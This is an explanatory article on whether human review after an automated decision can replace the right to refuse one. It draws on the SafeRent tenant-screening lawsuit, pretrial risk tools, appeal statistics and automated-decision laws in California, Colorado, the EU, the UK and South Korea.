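# Can human review after the fact replace the right to refuse an automated decision?

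## What is the difference between refusing an automated decision and appealing one?

Organisations use computer systems to decide, or very nearly decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, an apartment or release from jail before trial. The law can protect people from a bad result in two main ways. The first is refusal, which prevents the automated decision, either because the law bans it or because the person opts out and a human decides from the start. The second is appeal, in which the system decides and the person then asks a human with the power to overturn the result to review the case. Some laws accept an appeal in place of a refusal. The National Law Review's *The CCPA and Automated Decision-Making Technologies (ADMT)* (2025) explains, for instance, that under California's new rules a business that offers such an appeal need not offer an opt-out.

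### One application, two routes

In early 2021 Mary Louis applied for an apartment at the Granada Highlands complex in Malden, Massachusetts. She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays the landlord much of a tenant's rent. The complex's manager, Metropolitan Management Group, screened tenants with software from SafeRent Solutions, which turns credit history, other debts and eviction records into a score between 200 and 800. Louis scored 324 and the complex required at least 443, according to a Guardian story reproduced in the AI Incident Database. On 27 May she learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy.

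Louis and another tenant later sued. Their *Amended Complaint* (2022) alleges that at 10:17 a.m. on 6 July, Louis wrote to Metropolitan offering references from two landlords and from employers, to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for sixteen years. Metropolitan replied at 10:21 that "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant ..." and invited her to apply again once she thought the screening would come out differently. She had already given notice on her old home, and ended up in an apartment that cost $200 a month more. These are allegations, and ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that the case ended in a settlement of over $2.2 million in which SafeRent admitted no fault.

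Suppose that Louis had instead had a right to refuse, and had used it when she applied. A leasing agent would have opened her file in March with nothing yet decided, and would have seen the poor credit history together with the voucher and the references. The agent might still have said no. Refusal settles who decides and when; it promises nothing about the answer. But Louis would not have had to talk anybody out of a rejection that already stood. (The managers of the building she moved into did not score her by algorithm, and they took her.)

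People can refuse an automated decision only if they know it is coming. The May email mentioned a score, but Shelterforce (2025) reports that Louis didn't understand that an algorithm, not a person, had judged her until a legal aid lawyer explained it months later. A right to refuse would have helped her only if somebody had told her in March how the complex chose its tenants.

A third arrangement, concurrent review, falls between refusal and appeal. A human sees the system's recommendation and decides before anything takes effect. The table puts all three on one timeline, with the dates from Louis's case to show when a human could first have considered her application.

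| | Refusal | Concurrent review | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application arrives | A ban applies, or the applicant opts out | The system scores the applicant | The system scores the applicant |
| Decision | A human decides on the file | A human decides with the recommendation in view | The system's denial takes effect |
| Afterwards | Nothing further | Nothing further | The applicant learns of the denial and asks for review; a human looks again and can reverse it |
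| Earliest human judgment for Louis | March 2021 | Before the email of 27 May | 6 July, forty days after the denial |

Real laws mix refusal and appeal. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) reports that many scholars read this phrase as a ban with exceptions. Where an exception applies, the protection works much like an appeal. The same paper describes a hypothetical insurance customer, Jane, who can phone the company and ask a human to reconsider the automated decision that shaped her contract.

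### When is a decision automated at all?

SafeRent's lawyers argued that the company never made the final decision. It scored applicants and sent a report to landlords, who accepted or rejected the applicants. On that account, a human was involved in each decision, and Louis's case was one of concurrent review.

Whether that is right depends on what the human did. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) offer a usable test, although they did not govern a Massachusetts rental in 2021. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If Metropolitan's staff could not override the screening, they would not meet the authority requirement. They would probably not meet the analysis requirement either,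 since the plaintiffs allege that SafeRent gives landlords only a score, without the credit or eviction details behind it. Metropolitan does not seem unusual in this. Upturn, a US research and advocacy group, observes in its *Comments to the FHFA on Tenant Protections for Enterprise-Backed Multifamily* that landlords are inclined to defer to whatever a screening report concludes.

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or in effect makes, without a human weighing the case, even if a human is officially the decision-maker. An adverse decision is one that goes against the person, such as a denial, a rejection or an order of detention.

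### Two kinds of error

A screening system can reject a tenant who would have paid, which is a wrong denial, or accept one who will not pay, which is a wrong approval. These plain names are safer than "false positive" and "false negative", which different authors use in opposite ways. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, uses "false positive" when a judge jails somebody who would not have offended. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) uses "false negative" for a mistaken prediction of reoffending that penalises the defendant.

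*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a denial can be wrong. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant will pay the rent and 0 if not. A perfect decision would equal *y*, but the landlord can't know *y* yet, so the landlord relies on a rule that approves the applicant if *p*(*x*), the probability that a person with characteristics *x* will pay, is above some cut-off τ. The software can only approximate this rule, because it has only an estimate of that probability and only the facts on file, which may contain mistakes.

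A denial can therefore misjudge the person (she would have paid), or it can misapply the landlord's own rule (her true characteristics put her above τ, but a faulty record or model put her below). A reviewer who checks the file for mistakes will find some errors of the second kind, but will miss cases where the file is accurate and the person is a better tenant than it suggests. Louis claimed that her credit report was a poor guide to whether she paid rent, not that it was false, and she had sixteen years of evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues call this neglected overruling evidence, and count it as grounds for reversal by the decision-maker's own standards. They also distinguish contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse, where a person accepts the decision as correct and changes herself until she passes. Louis asked to contest her denial, but Metropolitan offered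 her recourse by inviting her to reapply.

Appeals bring up wrong denials but almost never wrong approvals, because a tenant who is approved by mistake does not complain. The exception is when the person has an opponent, as in court, where a prosecutor can argue against release. Otherwise, an appeal can change a result only in the applicant's favour. Appeals also can't correct a system whose mistakes favour some groups. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* suggests that decision-makers may deliberately overlook mistakes that benefit socially dominant groups, and the people who benefit have no reason to report them.

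This one-sidedness is why appeals matter. Wrong approvals tend to come to light on their own, when a tenant stops paying rent or a defendant misses a court date, but wrong denials leave no such evidence. Nobody will ever observe whether Louis would have paid her rent at Granada Highlands. Bail researchers call this the selective labels problem. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it, outcomes exist only for the people whom judges release, so nobody can check what the people they jailed would have done. If someone who was wrongly denied doesn't challenge the decision, the organisation will probably go on believing that its system was right.

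### How a criminal justice risk tool works

Much of the best evidence on how humans handle a machine's advice comes from criminal courts, where judges use risk tools, which estimate the chance that a person will miss court, get rearrested or reoffend. Most of these tools just add up points, so they are much simpler than the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a prominent American example. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the initiative that supports courts in using the tool, explains the scoring. The PSA uses nine recorded facts, including age at arrest, pending charges, earlier convictions and earlier missed court dates. It scores each outcome on a different set of these facts, giving more points to those more strongly associated with that outcome. Four facts count toward the risk of missing court: a pending charge, any prior conviction, a missed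 court date in the past two years, and a missed court date more than two years ago. The total is converted to a scale from 1 to 6. A separate total is converted to the same scale for the risk of a new arrest, and a third determines a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

A grid called the release conditions matrix then converts each pair of scores into a recommended level of release, from no conditions up to frequent check-ins or electronic monitoring. A judge makes the decision and may consider the charge, the lawyers' arguments and the defendant's circumstances.

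New York City's tool is similar, but it starts everyone at 25 points and subtracts some for each unfavourable fact, so a high score means a good chance of returning to court, according to the NYC Criminal Justice Agency's *Updated Release Assessment*. The score and the severity of the charge together determine one of three recommendations: release on recognizance (a promise to return), "consider all options", or not recommended for release on recognizance. Only people facing felony charges can receive "consider all options". Staff complete the assessment before the defendant first appears before a judge, which makes this concurrent review.

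An override occurs when the judge departs from the tool's recommendation. An upward override treats the person more harshly than the tool recommended, and a downward override treats them more leniently. Unlike an appeal, concurrent review can change a result in either direction and does not require a complaint.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish two influences that can lead a judge to override an automated tool. The tool uses only recorded facts. The judge also sees facts that no database holds, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but is affected by noise too, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. An override based on unrecorded facts can improve on the tool's decision, while one based on noise makes decisions worse on average, and an outside observer can't tell which kind it is.

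The tools' predictions are far from perfect. One systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi covered six pretrial instruments and found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC, a standard measure, is roughly the chance that a tool ranks a random person who goes on to fail as riskier than a random person who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

### The cut-off is a choice of values

Someone has to choose the threshold at which a probability becomes a recommendation. Suppose each defendant in a group has a 35% chance of reoffending, and that estimate is exactly right. If the court classes them as high risk and detains them, 65 of every hundred people it locks up would not have reoffended. If it releases them, 35 of every hundred will reoffend. More data won't settle which is worse, because that depends on how bad one thinks it is to jail a harmless person compared with freeing a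 dangerous one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter".

The people who run these systems more or less acknowledge this. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* leaves the level of release in each box of the grid to a local policy team, which typically includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police. In tenant screening, the choice is commercial. According to the *Amended Complaint*, landlords pick the minimum score in consultation with SafeRent, and may set different minimums depending on how full the building is. An applicant whose circumstances haven't changed could therefore pass when many units are empty and fail when few are.

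A reviewer who hears appeals case by case will normally take the cut-off as given. So an applicant who scores 442 when the minimum is 443, and whose file is accurate, has no mistake to point to, even if the real problem is that the landlord chose an unreasonable minimum.

### From a power to a correction

Monica Douglas, the other tenant in the lawsuit, did get an appeal. By her account, Corcoran Management rejected her in July 2021 because of her SafeRent score. She wrote back that the eviction on her record had happened because a landlord wanted the unit for a relative, and that she had more than 26 good years with another landlord. She was turned down in a letter dated 26 August. In early September she tried again with a document she had drafted with City Life/Vida Urbana, a housing advocacy group, and Corcoran eventually accepted her. Meanwhile, she stayed until mid-November in an apartment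 she had wanted to leave after a shooting on the site.

Corcoran presumably had the same power to approve the request in August as it had in September, but the person who read the first appeal did not reverse the denial. If Douglas had given up then, as many people would, the error would have stood and the appeal process would still have looked adequate on paper. An appeal therefore needs more than a reviewer with the power to overturn a decision before it can replace a right to refuse.

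## Which laws let an appeal take the place of refusal?

California's new privacy regulations require more than a reviewer who can overturn a decision before an appeal can replace an opt-out. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025). Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, so there is no record yet of how these appeals turn out.

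### California's human appeal exception

The regulations cover "significant decisions", which provide or deny loans and other financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. They bind only businesses, not courts or government offices. Section 7221 requires a business to let people opt out of having its technology make such a decision about them. Subsection (b)(1) exempts a business from this requirement if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision.

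Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's text, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must know how to interpret and use the output of the system that made it. The reviewer must analyse that output and any other information relevant to changing the decision, and must consider whatever the person sends in support of the appeal. The business must explain how to appeal and keep the process easy, with few steps.

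These conditions are almost the same as the ones that decide whether a human was involved in the original decision. If an employee with the right knowledge and authority analyses the output before the decision takes effect, the regulations don't treat the decision as automated, and the business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal. The exception in effect lets a business postpone human review until somebody complains, but it adds an explicit duty to consider the person's own evidence.

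The exception does not require the reviewer to be independent of the manager who chose the software, or specify how much weight the reviewer should give the first decision. It also does not require the business to suspend the decision during the appeal, so a landlord could rent the apartment to someone else before the appeal is decided.

Appealing also takes more effort than opting out. A business must offer at least two ways to opt out, and it can't require people to create an account or formally verify their identity. It needs to offer only one way to appeal, and it must verify the identity of anyone who uses it. Verification is presumably meant to stop impostors from accessing someone's file, but it adds a step for a person who has just had a decision go against them.

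The regulations are stronger on notice. A business that relies on the exception must tell people about the appeal no later than when it collects their data for the system. It must also explain in plain language which categories of information affect the output and how it uses the output to make the decision, although it can leave out trade secrets. Under such rules, Mary Louis would have learned in March that the complex would use software to evaluate her, and the complex could have refused to consider her appeal only if it had offered her an opt-out.

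A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses its system solely for hiring, solely for admission to schools and training programmes, or solely for allocating work and pay, provided that the system works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A job applicant rejected by a résumé screener may therefore have no way to reach a human under these rules. The exceptions don't cover dismissal, demotion, promotion, loans, housing or healthcare, so for those decisions the business has to choose between an opt-out and an appeal.

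### What changed between the drafts

The largest change narrowed which systems the rules cover. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) included technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision, as well as technology that replaced one. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so it excludes decisions that a person genuinely reviews as they are made. The law firm Manatt observes in *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* that this brings California closer to European and British law, which focus on fully automated decisions.

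Business groups had pressed for this. CalChamber (2025), a California business association, argued that opt-outs should apply only to significant decisions in which no human takes part. Other commenters feared that the rules would be too narrow. One warned that deleting the draft's references to artificial intelligence would let companies call their algorithms AI and claim to be exempt. The California Privacy Protection Agency disagreed, replying that the definition covers any technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisions. These arguments were about the scope of the rules rather than the quality of appeals, but scope affects appeals because a business has a reason to offer an appeal only where it would otherwise have to offer an opt-out.

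The California Privacy Protection Agency also rewrote the appeal exception, deleting the word "qualified" from the draft's description of the human reviewer. The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the exception now spells out the relevant qualifications. The deletion therefore doesn't lower the standard on paper, but the listed qualifications mostly concern the software's output. A leasing agent could understand a tenant score and still not know how to weigh sixteen years of references against it.

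The agency wanted to stop businesses from using the exception for risky systems that "lack adequate human review", but it also wanted to give businesses flexibility in how they answer people's concerns. Its explanation of the section includes no estimate of how many wrong decisions the appeals would correct. This omission is harder to excuse because the appeal replaces the opt-out instead of adding to it.

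An earlier draft also contained an exception for security, fraud prevention and safety, which the agency had intended for the profiling of workers, students and people in public places. When the agency removed those uses from this part of the rules, it removed the exception too. It reasoned that businesses could still protect themselves through the appeal exception and their right to reject fraudulent opt-out requests. For example, a lender worried about fraudsters opting out of its checks can keep every applicant in the automated system and offer appeals instead.

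The agency also relaxed the exceptions for hiring and work allocation. The draft would have required a business to evaluate its system for accuracy and discrimination, and to adopt policies and training to keep the system accurate and nondiscriminatory. The final text requires only that the system work and not unlawfully discriminate. The agency said it wanted to simplify implementation. These exceptions don't include an appeal, so the people they affect lost a proposed check on the system without gaining a human reviewer.

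### Colorado gives a review but no opt-out

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 gives people no right to refuse an automated decision, so there is no such right for an appeal to replace. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026), it replaces the state's earlier attempt to regulate AI in important decisions, which was never settled.

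The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers more systems than California's rules do. It applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, for example by scoring or ranking people. The law applies even when a human makes the final decision, so SafeRent could not have avoided it by pointing out that landlords made the final choice. The act also covers essential government services and public benefits, but it largely exempts many healthcare organisations and treats insurers subject to the state's existing algorithm rules as compliant.

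After an adverse decision, the organisation has thirty days to describe the system's role and explain the person's rights. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and have a human reconsider the decision. Colorado's definition of "meaningful human review" is stricter than California's conditions. The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's limits and the main factors behind it, and must not "default to the system output".

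That last requirement is aimed at automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should have changed the decision. It will be hard to enforce without comparing many decisions, because a reviewer who studies the file before agreeing with the score leaves much the same record as one who only glances at the score.

The right to correct data doesn't help a person whose file is accurate, because the act doesn't require an organisation to correct opinions, predictions or scores. Louis had no false entry to remove. She would have needed the human review, in which the reviewer could have treated her landlords' references as primary evidence.

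However, the organisation owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. A lender whose automated system turns down thousands of people a week might argue that it can't reasonably review every denial, even though errors can also accumulate at that volume. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review right by 1 January 2027, and those rules could narrow this exception or leave it as broad as it is now.

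Enforcement looks weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and the act gives individuals no new right to sue. Until 2030, organisations will usually have sixty days to fix a violation before facing action, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the department of law $46,190 to implement the act in the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee.

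The older Colorado Privacy Act gives consumers a separate right to opt out of certain profiling used in important decisions about them. It does not cover people in their role as employees or job applicants, but they can use the new review right. The new act preserves existing rights, so an organisation can't avoid the opt-out by offering review instead.

### California's rule for dismissals

California's SB 947 requires human review before a decision to discipline or dismiss a worker. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* describes it as a revised version of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025.

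The statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a human to corroborate the decision, which amounts to compulsory concurrent review. If the human can't corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output.

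This check has an advantage over an appeal because the worker doesn't have to do anything. It covers people who would never have complained, and it happens while they are still being paid. If the case reaches a court or an agency and it turns out that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to show that it complied or that it didn't primarily rely on the system.

But the worker has no right to take part in the review. The employer doesn't have to tell the worker about it until it announces the decision, in a notice that must confirm that a human corroborated the output and name someone to contact for more information. The worker can also ask for a description of the data the system used, but nobody has to listen to the worker's side or reconsider the decision.

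Requiring a reviewer to "corroborate" an output is also rather one-sided, because the reviewer then looks for evidence that supports it. The statute lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. Suppose software recommends dismissing a delivery worker because of poor customer ratings. The reviewer could reread the ratings and the attached reviews, confirm that the ratings are poor, and sign off. In an appeal, the reviewer would at least have to read the worker's explanation that the customers were angry about a broken app.

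The two California regimes overlap. SB 947 leaves employers subject to the privacy agency's rules, which treat dismissal as a significant decision. But if the person who corroborates a dismissal also meets the agency's three conditions for human involvement, the dismissal no longer counts as automated under those rules. An employer that complies thoroughly with SB 947 may therefore not have to offer its workers an appeal.

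### The European Union treats appeal as a condition

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

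A California landlord may automate a decision if they offer an appeal. A landlord in the EU must first show that one of the three exceptions applies (necessity, legal authorization or the applicant's consent), and must then offer an appeal as well. If none applies, even an excellent appeal process won't make the automated decision lawful. Where the landlord relies on consent, the applicant keeps a real power to refuse, at least if saying no carries no penalty.

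The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the restriction in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for details of how it had scored her. SCHUFA argued, much as SafeRent did, that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the lender often would not have the information about the score that the applicant needed. They also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

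The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting the work between a company that calculates the score and one that formally makes the decision. Appeals are still difficult in practice. A reviewer at the credit agency can correct a score but can't grant the loan, and the loan officer who can grant it may not understand the score, so a useful review probably needs both people.

In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers, a case that bears more directly on whether an appeal can replace human involvement at the start. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French data protection regulator, which cooperated on the case. Uber temporarily deactivated some accounts over suspected fraud and deactivated others, temporarily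 or permanently, over low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in those decisions.

Uber says it will challenge the fine. According to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the affected drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income."

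If Uber's fine is upheld, that will suggest that a dispute process doesn't make up for the lack of a human when the decision is made. The case would be limited evidence for this, because the authority also faulted Uber for not informing drivers adequately, and the two disagree about how much human review there was. California's rules could produce the opposite result on similar facts. They cover the termination of independent contractors, and a company wouldn't have to offer its drivers an opt-out if its dispute process met the conditions of section 7221(b)(1).

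The EU may loosen Article 22. In a package dated 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*), the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of circumstances in which organisations may automate decisions. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. At present, people can readily argue that automation isn't "necessary" when a human is available to decide. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandons the model of a prohibition with limited exceptions.

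The change may not survive, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have removed it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report, forecasts that the European Parliament will settle its own position in February 2027. The two institutions must then negotiate a common text, and the existing article applies until they adopt one.

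### Britain, South Korea and US federal agencies

The United Kingdom already lets an appeal replace refusal more broadly than California does. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. For most personal data, an organisation no longer has to show a contractual need, explicit consent or a specific law before it makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement. Instead, it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

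A California business can still choose to offer an opt-out, but under the British act most people have no opt-out and appeal is the normal protection. The act requires human intervention but doesn't list what the reviewer must know or consider, although ministers can add detail through regulations.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act comes closer to a true right to refuse. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 has let people reject a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. Unless it has a good reason not to, the organisation must either stop applying the decision or take a step such as having a human process the case again. The second option looks much like an appeal. People also can't reject a decision based on consent, a statute or a contract, and can ask only for an explanation or a similar response. This exception probably covers many decisions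 about loans and jobs.

In March 2024, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies, in memorandum M-24-10, to provide human consideration and remedies when they used AI that affected people's rights, and to let people opt out in favour of a human where practicable. Its April 2025 replacement, M-25-21, keeps timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, but omits the general opt-out from its list of minimum practices. Agencies can still offer an opt-out, and other laws may require them to.

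### The laws side by side

The table describes the protections in the laws and guidance, not how well they work. "Replace" means an organisation can avoid an opt-out or a ban by offering an appeal.

| Law or guidance | Is refusal available? | Is an appeal available? | Can an appeal replace refusal? | What must the reviewer be able to do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations, from January 2027 | Yes, by opting out, unless an exception applies | Yes, if the business chooses the appeal exception | Yes | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, consider the person's evidence and change the decision |
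| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | No, though the separate Colorado Privacy Act has an opt-out for some profiling | Yes, to the extent commercially reasonable | No: the act contains no opt-out to replace | Use training and primary evidence, understand the output, avoid defaulting to it and override the decision |
| California SB 947, from July 2027 | Yes, through a ban on relying solely on a system to discipline or dismiss | No | No | Corroborate the output before the decision, or stop the employer from using it |
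| GDPR Article 22 | Yes, through a restriction with three exceptions | Yes, where a contract or consent justifies automation; otherwise the authorising law sets the safeguards | Not by itself: an exception must apply first | Intervene, hear the person's view and deal with the challenge |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Mostly no, with stricter limits for sensitive data | Yes | Yes, by default for most data | Provide human intervention and deal with representations and challenges; regulations may add detail |
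| South Korea, Article 37-2 | Yes, except where consent, a statute or a contract supports the decision | A human may process the case again after a refusal | Partly: human reprocessing can satisfy a refusal | Process the case again |
| US federal guidance M-25-21 (2025) | No general opt-out | Yes, where appropriate | The 2025 guidance keeps appeals and omits the earlier opt-out | Give a timely human review |

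## How many wrong decisions does an appeal reach and reverse?

None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that an appeal must correct. A California landlord could satisfy the appeal exception with a process that reverses almost no wrong denials. The share of wrong denials reversed depends partly on the reviewer and partly on how many wrongly rejected people reach one.

### From a wrong denial to a reversal

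A wrongly rejected person has to learn of the decision and of her right to appeal it. Then she has to appeal, and the reviewer has to reverse the decision. The correction rate is the share of all wrong adverse decisions that appeals reverse, whether or not the person appealed. It is the product of these steps:

correction rate = share informed × share of those who appeal × share of wrong decisions reversed on appeal

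Suppose that a screening system wrongly rejects 1,000 qualified people who apply for apartments. Of these, 80%, or 800 people, learn of the decision and their right to appeal. Ten per cent of those 800, or 80 people, appeal, and 70% of them, or 56 people, win. Appeals therefore correct 5.6% of the 1,000 errors and leave 944 uncorrected.

The landlord's statistics look much better. If 40 of the rightly rejected people also appeal and 4 of them win by mistake, reviewers reverse 60 of 120 decisions, an overturn rate of 50%. A manager could cite that rate as evidence that the reviewers are open-minded, which may be true. A critic could conclude from it that half of the system's rejections are wrong, when the true share is one in ten. Neither could tell from the rate that 944 wrongly rejected people got nothing.

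The table changes one assumption of the example at a time.

| Assumption | Errors corrected, out of 1,000 | Correction rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 56 | 5.6% | 50% |
| All the wrongly rejected people are informed | 70 | 7% | 53% |
| The reviewer reverses every wrong denial | 80 | 8% | 70% |
| Half of the informed, wrongly rejected people appeal | 280 | 28% | 65% |
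| 400 rightly rejected people appeal and 40 win | 56 | 5.6% | 20% |

Even a perfect reviewer would correct only 80 errors, because the other 920 people never appeal. A reviewer who habitually defers to the software would do worse than 70%. In this example, getting more people to appeal helps far more than improving the reviewer. The overturn rate can fall from 50% to 20% while appeals correct the same number of errors, because more people with weak cases appeal.

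When appeals correct so few errors, a small increase in wrong first decisions can also cancel out their benefit. An organisation that offers appeals may take a little less care over the first decision because it expects appeals to catch the mistakes. If the landlord's system wrongly rejected 1,060 applicants instead of 1,000, appeals would correct about 59 of those errors and leave 1,001, one more than if the landlord had kept the more careful system and offered no appeal.

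### Why the right people might appeal

The example assumes that only a tenth of the informed victims appeal. On one respectable theory, most of them would. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that a legal system can have reason to spend money on appeals instead of better trials because disappointed litigants have information about mistakes, and appeals use that information. Better trials cost more in every case, whereas an appeals court hears only the cases brought to it.

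The same reasoning supports letting an appeal replace refusal. If a lender has a human examine every application from the start, most of that work will change nothing. If only the wrongly rejected applicants appeal, the lender can make the same corrections with far fewer hours of review.

Whether people appeal wrong decisions depends on the cost of appealing. Shavell gives the condition in a footnote to his *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996). Let *R*c be what a person can expect to gain from an appeal if the first decision was wrong, and *R*n what she can expect to gain if it was right. *R*c is larger because the reviewer is more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a correct one. If the cost of an appeal, *c*, lies between the two, so that *R*c > *c* > *R*n, people appeal if and only if the decision was wrong.

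Suppose the apartment is worth $2,400 to an applicant, the amount Mary Louis's extra $200 a month came to over a year. If a wrongly rejected applicant has a 70% chance of winning, her appeal is worth $1,680. If a rightly rejected applicant has a 10% chance, his is worth $240. When an appeal takes $500 worth of time and paperwork, she appeals and he doesn't. When it takes only $100 worth, both appeal, and Shavell would add a fee to deter him from appealing. When it takes $2,000 worth, neither appeals, and Shavell would add a subsidy, which in practice might mean free legal help.

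When the cost falls in the right range, all 800 informed victims in the rental example appeal, and the correction rate rises from 5.6% to 56%.

However, the theory assumes that people have some idea of whether a decision was wrong when they weigh the value of appealing against the cost. A litigant does because she has sat through a trial and heard the evidence, but a rejected tenant may have seen only a score. The reviewer must also be able to tell wrong denials from right ones. If wrongly and rightly denied applicants have the same chance of winning, *R*c equals *R*n, and no fee or subsidy can separate the two groups.

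In *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995), Edward Schwartz argued that the theory undermined itself, because a rational judge who knew that only wronged people appeal would reverse every decision. Everyone would then have a reason to appeal, and the judge could no longer infer anything from an appeal. Shavell replied that appeals judges decide on what happened at trial and do not draw inferences from the appeal itself. He had asked teachers of civil procedure, who agreed that it would look unseemly for a judge to cite the appeal as a reason. That seems a fair reply for courts, but a company's reviewer works under no such rule of procedure. So far, though, the evidence points more often to too few appeals than to too many.

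Appeals could also prevent some errors from being made, and the correction rate would not count these. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a decision-maker who would like to depart from the correct decision but can foresee when a litigant will appeal. In the basic model, the decision-maker stays just close enough to the correct decision to avoid an appeal, so nobody appeals. On this view, a low number of appeals could mean that the threat of appeal is keeping decisions close to correct.

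In the same model, the decision-maker can depart from the correct result by up to the cost of an appeal without provoking one, so nobody would appeal a wrongful debt of $500 if fighting it costs $2,000. Shavell adds that the threat of appeal is weaker where only one side can appeal, as when somebody contests a Social Security award. Scoring software can't anticipate an appeal, so the threat of one can improve it only if reversals bother the people who run it enough to make them change it.

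### Medicare Advantage: few appeals, many reversals

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many people in Medicare, the US public health programme for older and disabled people. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval, called prior authorization, before receiving some services. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses the data that insurers must send to the federal government. Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Only 11.5% of those denials were appealed, but insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

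Multiplying the two shares shows that appeals changed about 9.3% of the denials, or some 380,000. The correction rate is the share of wrong denials that appeals changed, and it can't be calculated because nobody knows how many denials were wrong. The published data are compatible with widely different rates, depending on how many of the roughly 3.6 million unappealed denials were wrong. If we generously assume that insurers decided every appeal correctly, appeals corrected about 51% of all errors if a tenth of the unappealed denials were wrong, 17% if half were wrong, and 11.5% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

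KFF points out that a reversal may mean that the insurer should have approved the original request, or that the request lacked a document. In the second case, the insurer was arguably right to deny the request based on the information it had, even though the patient needed the treatment.

It is still odd that so few people appeal when more than four in five appeals succeed. On Shavell's account, many more people should appeal at that success rate, and on Schwartz's, nearly everyone should. A lack of knowledge about the patient's condition can't fully explain this, since a healthcare provider has already ordered the care. More likely, patients and providers don't know how good their chances are, or an appeal takes more time than they can spare. The share of denials that people appeal has risen only slowly from 7.5% in 2019.

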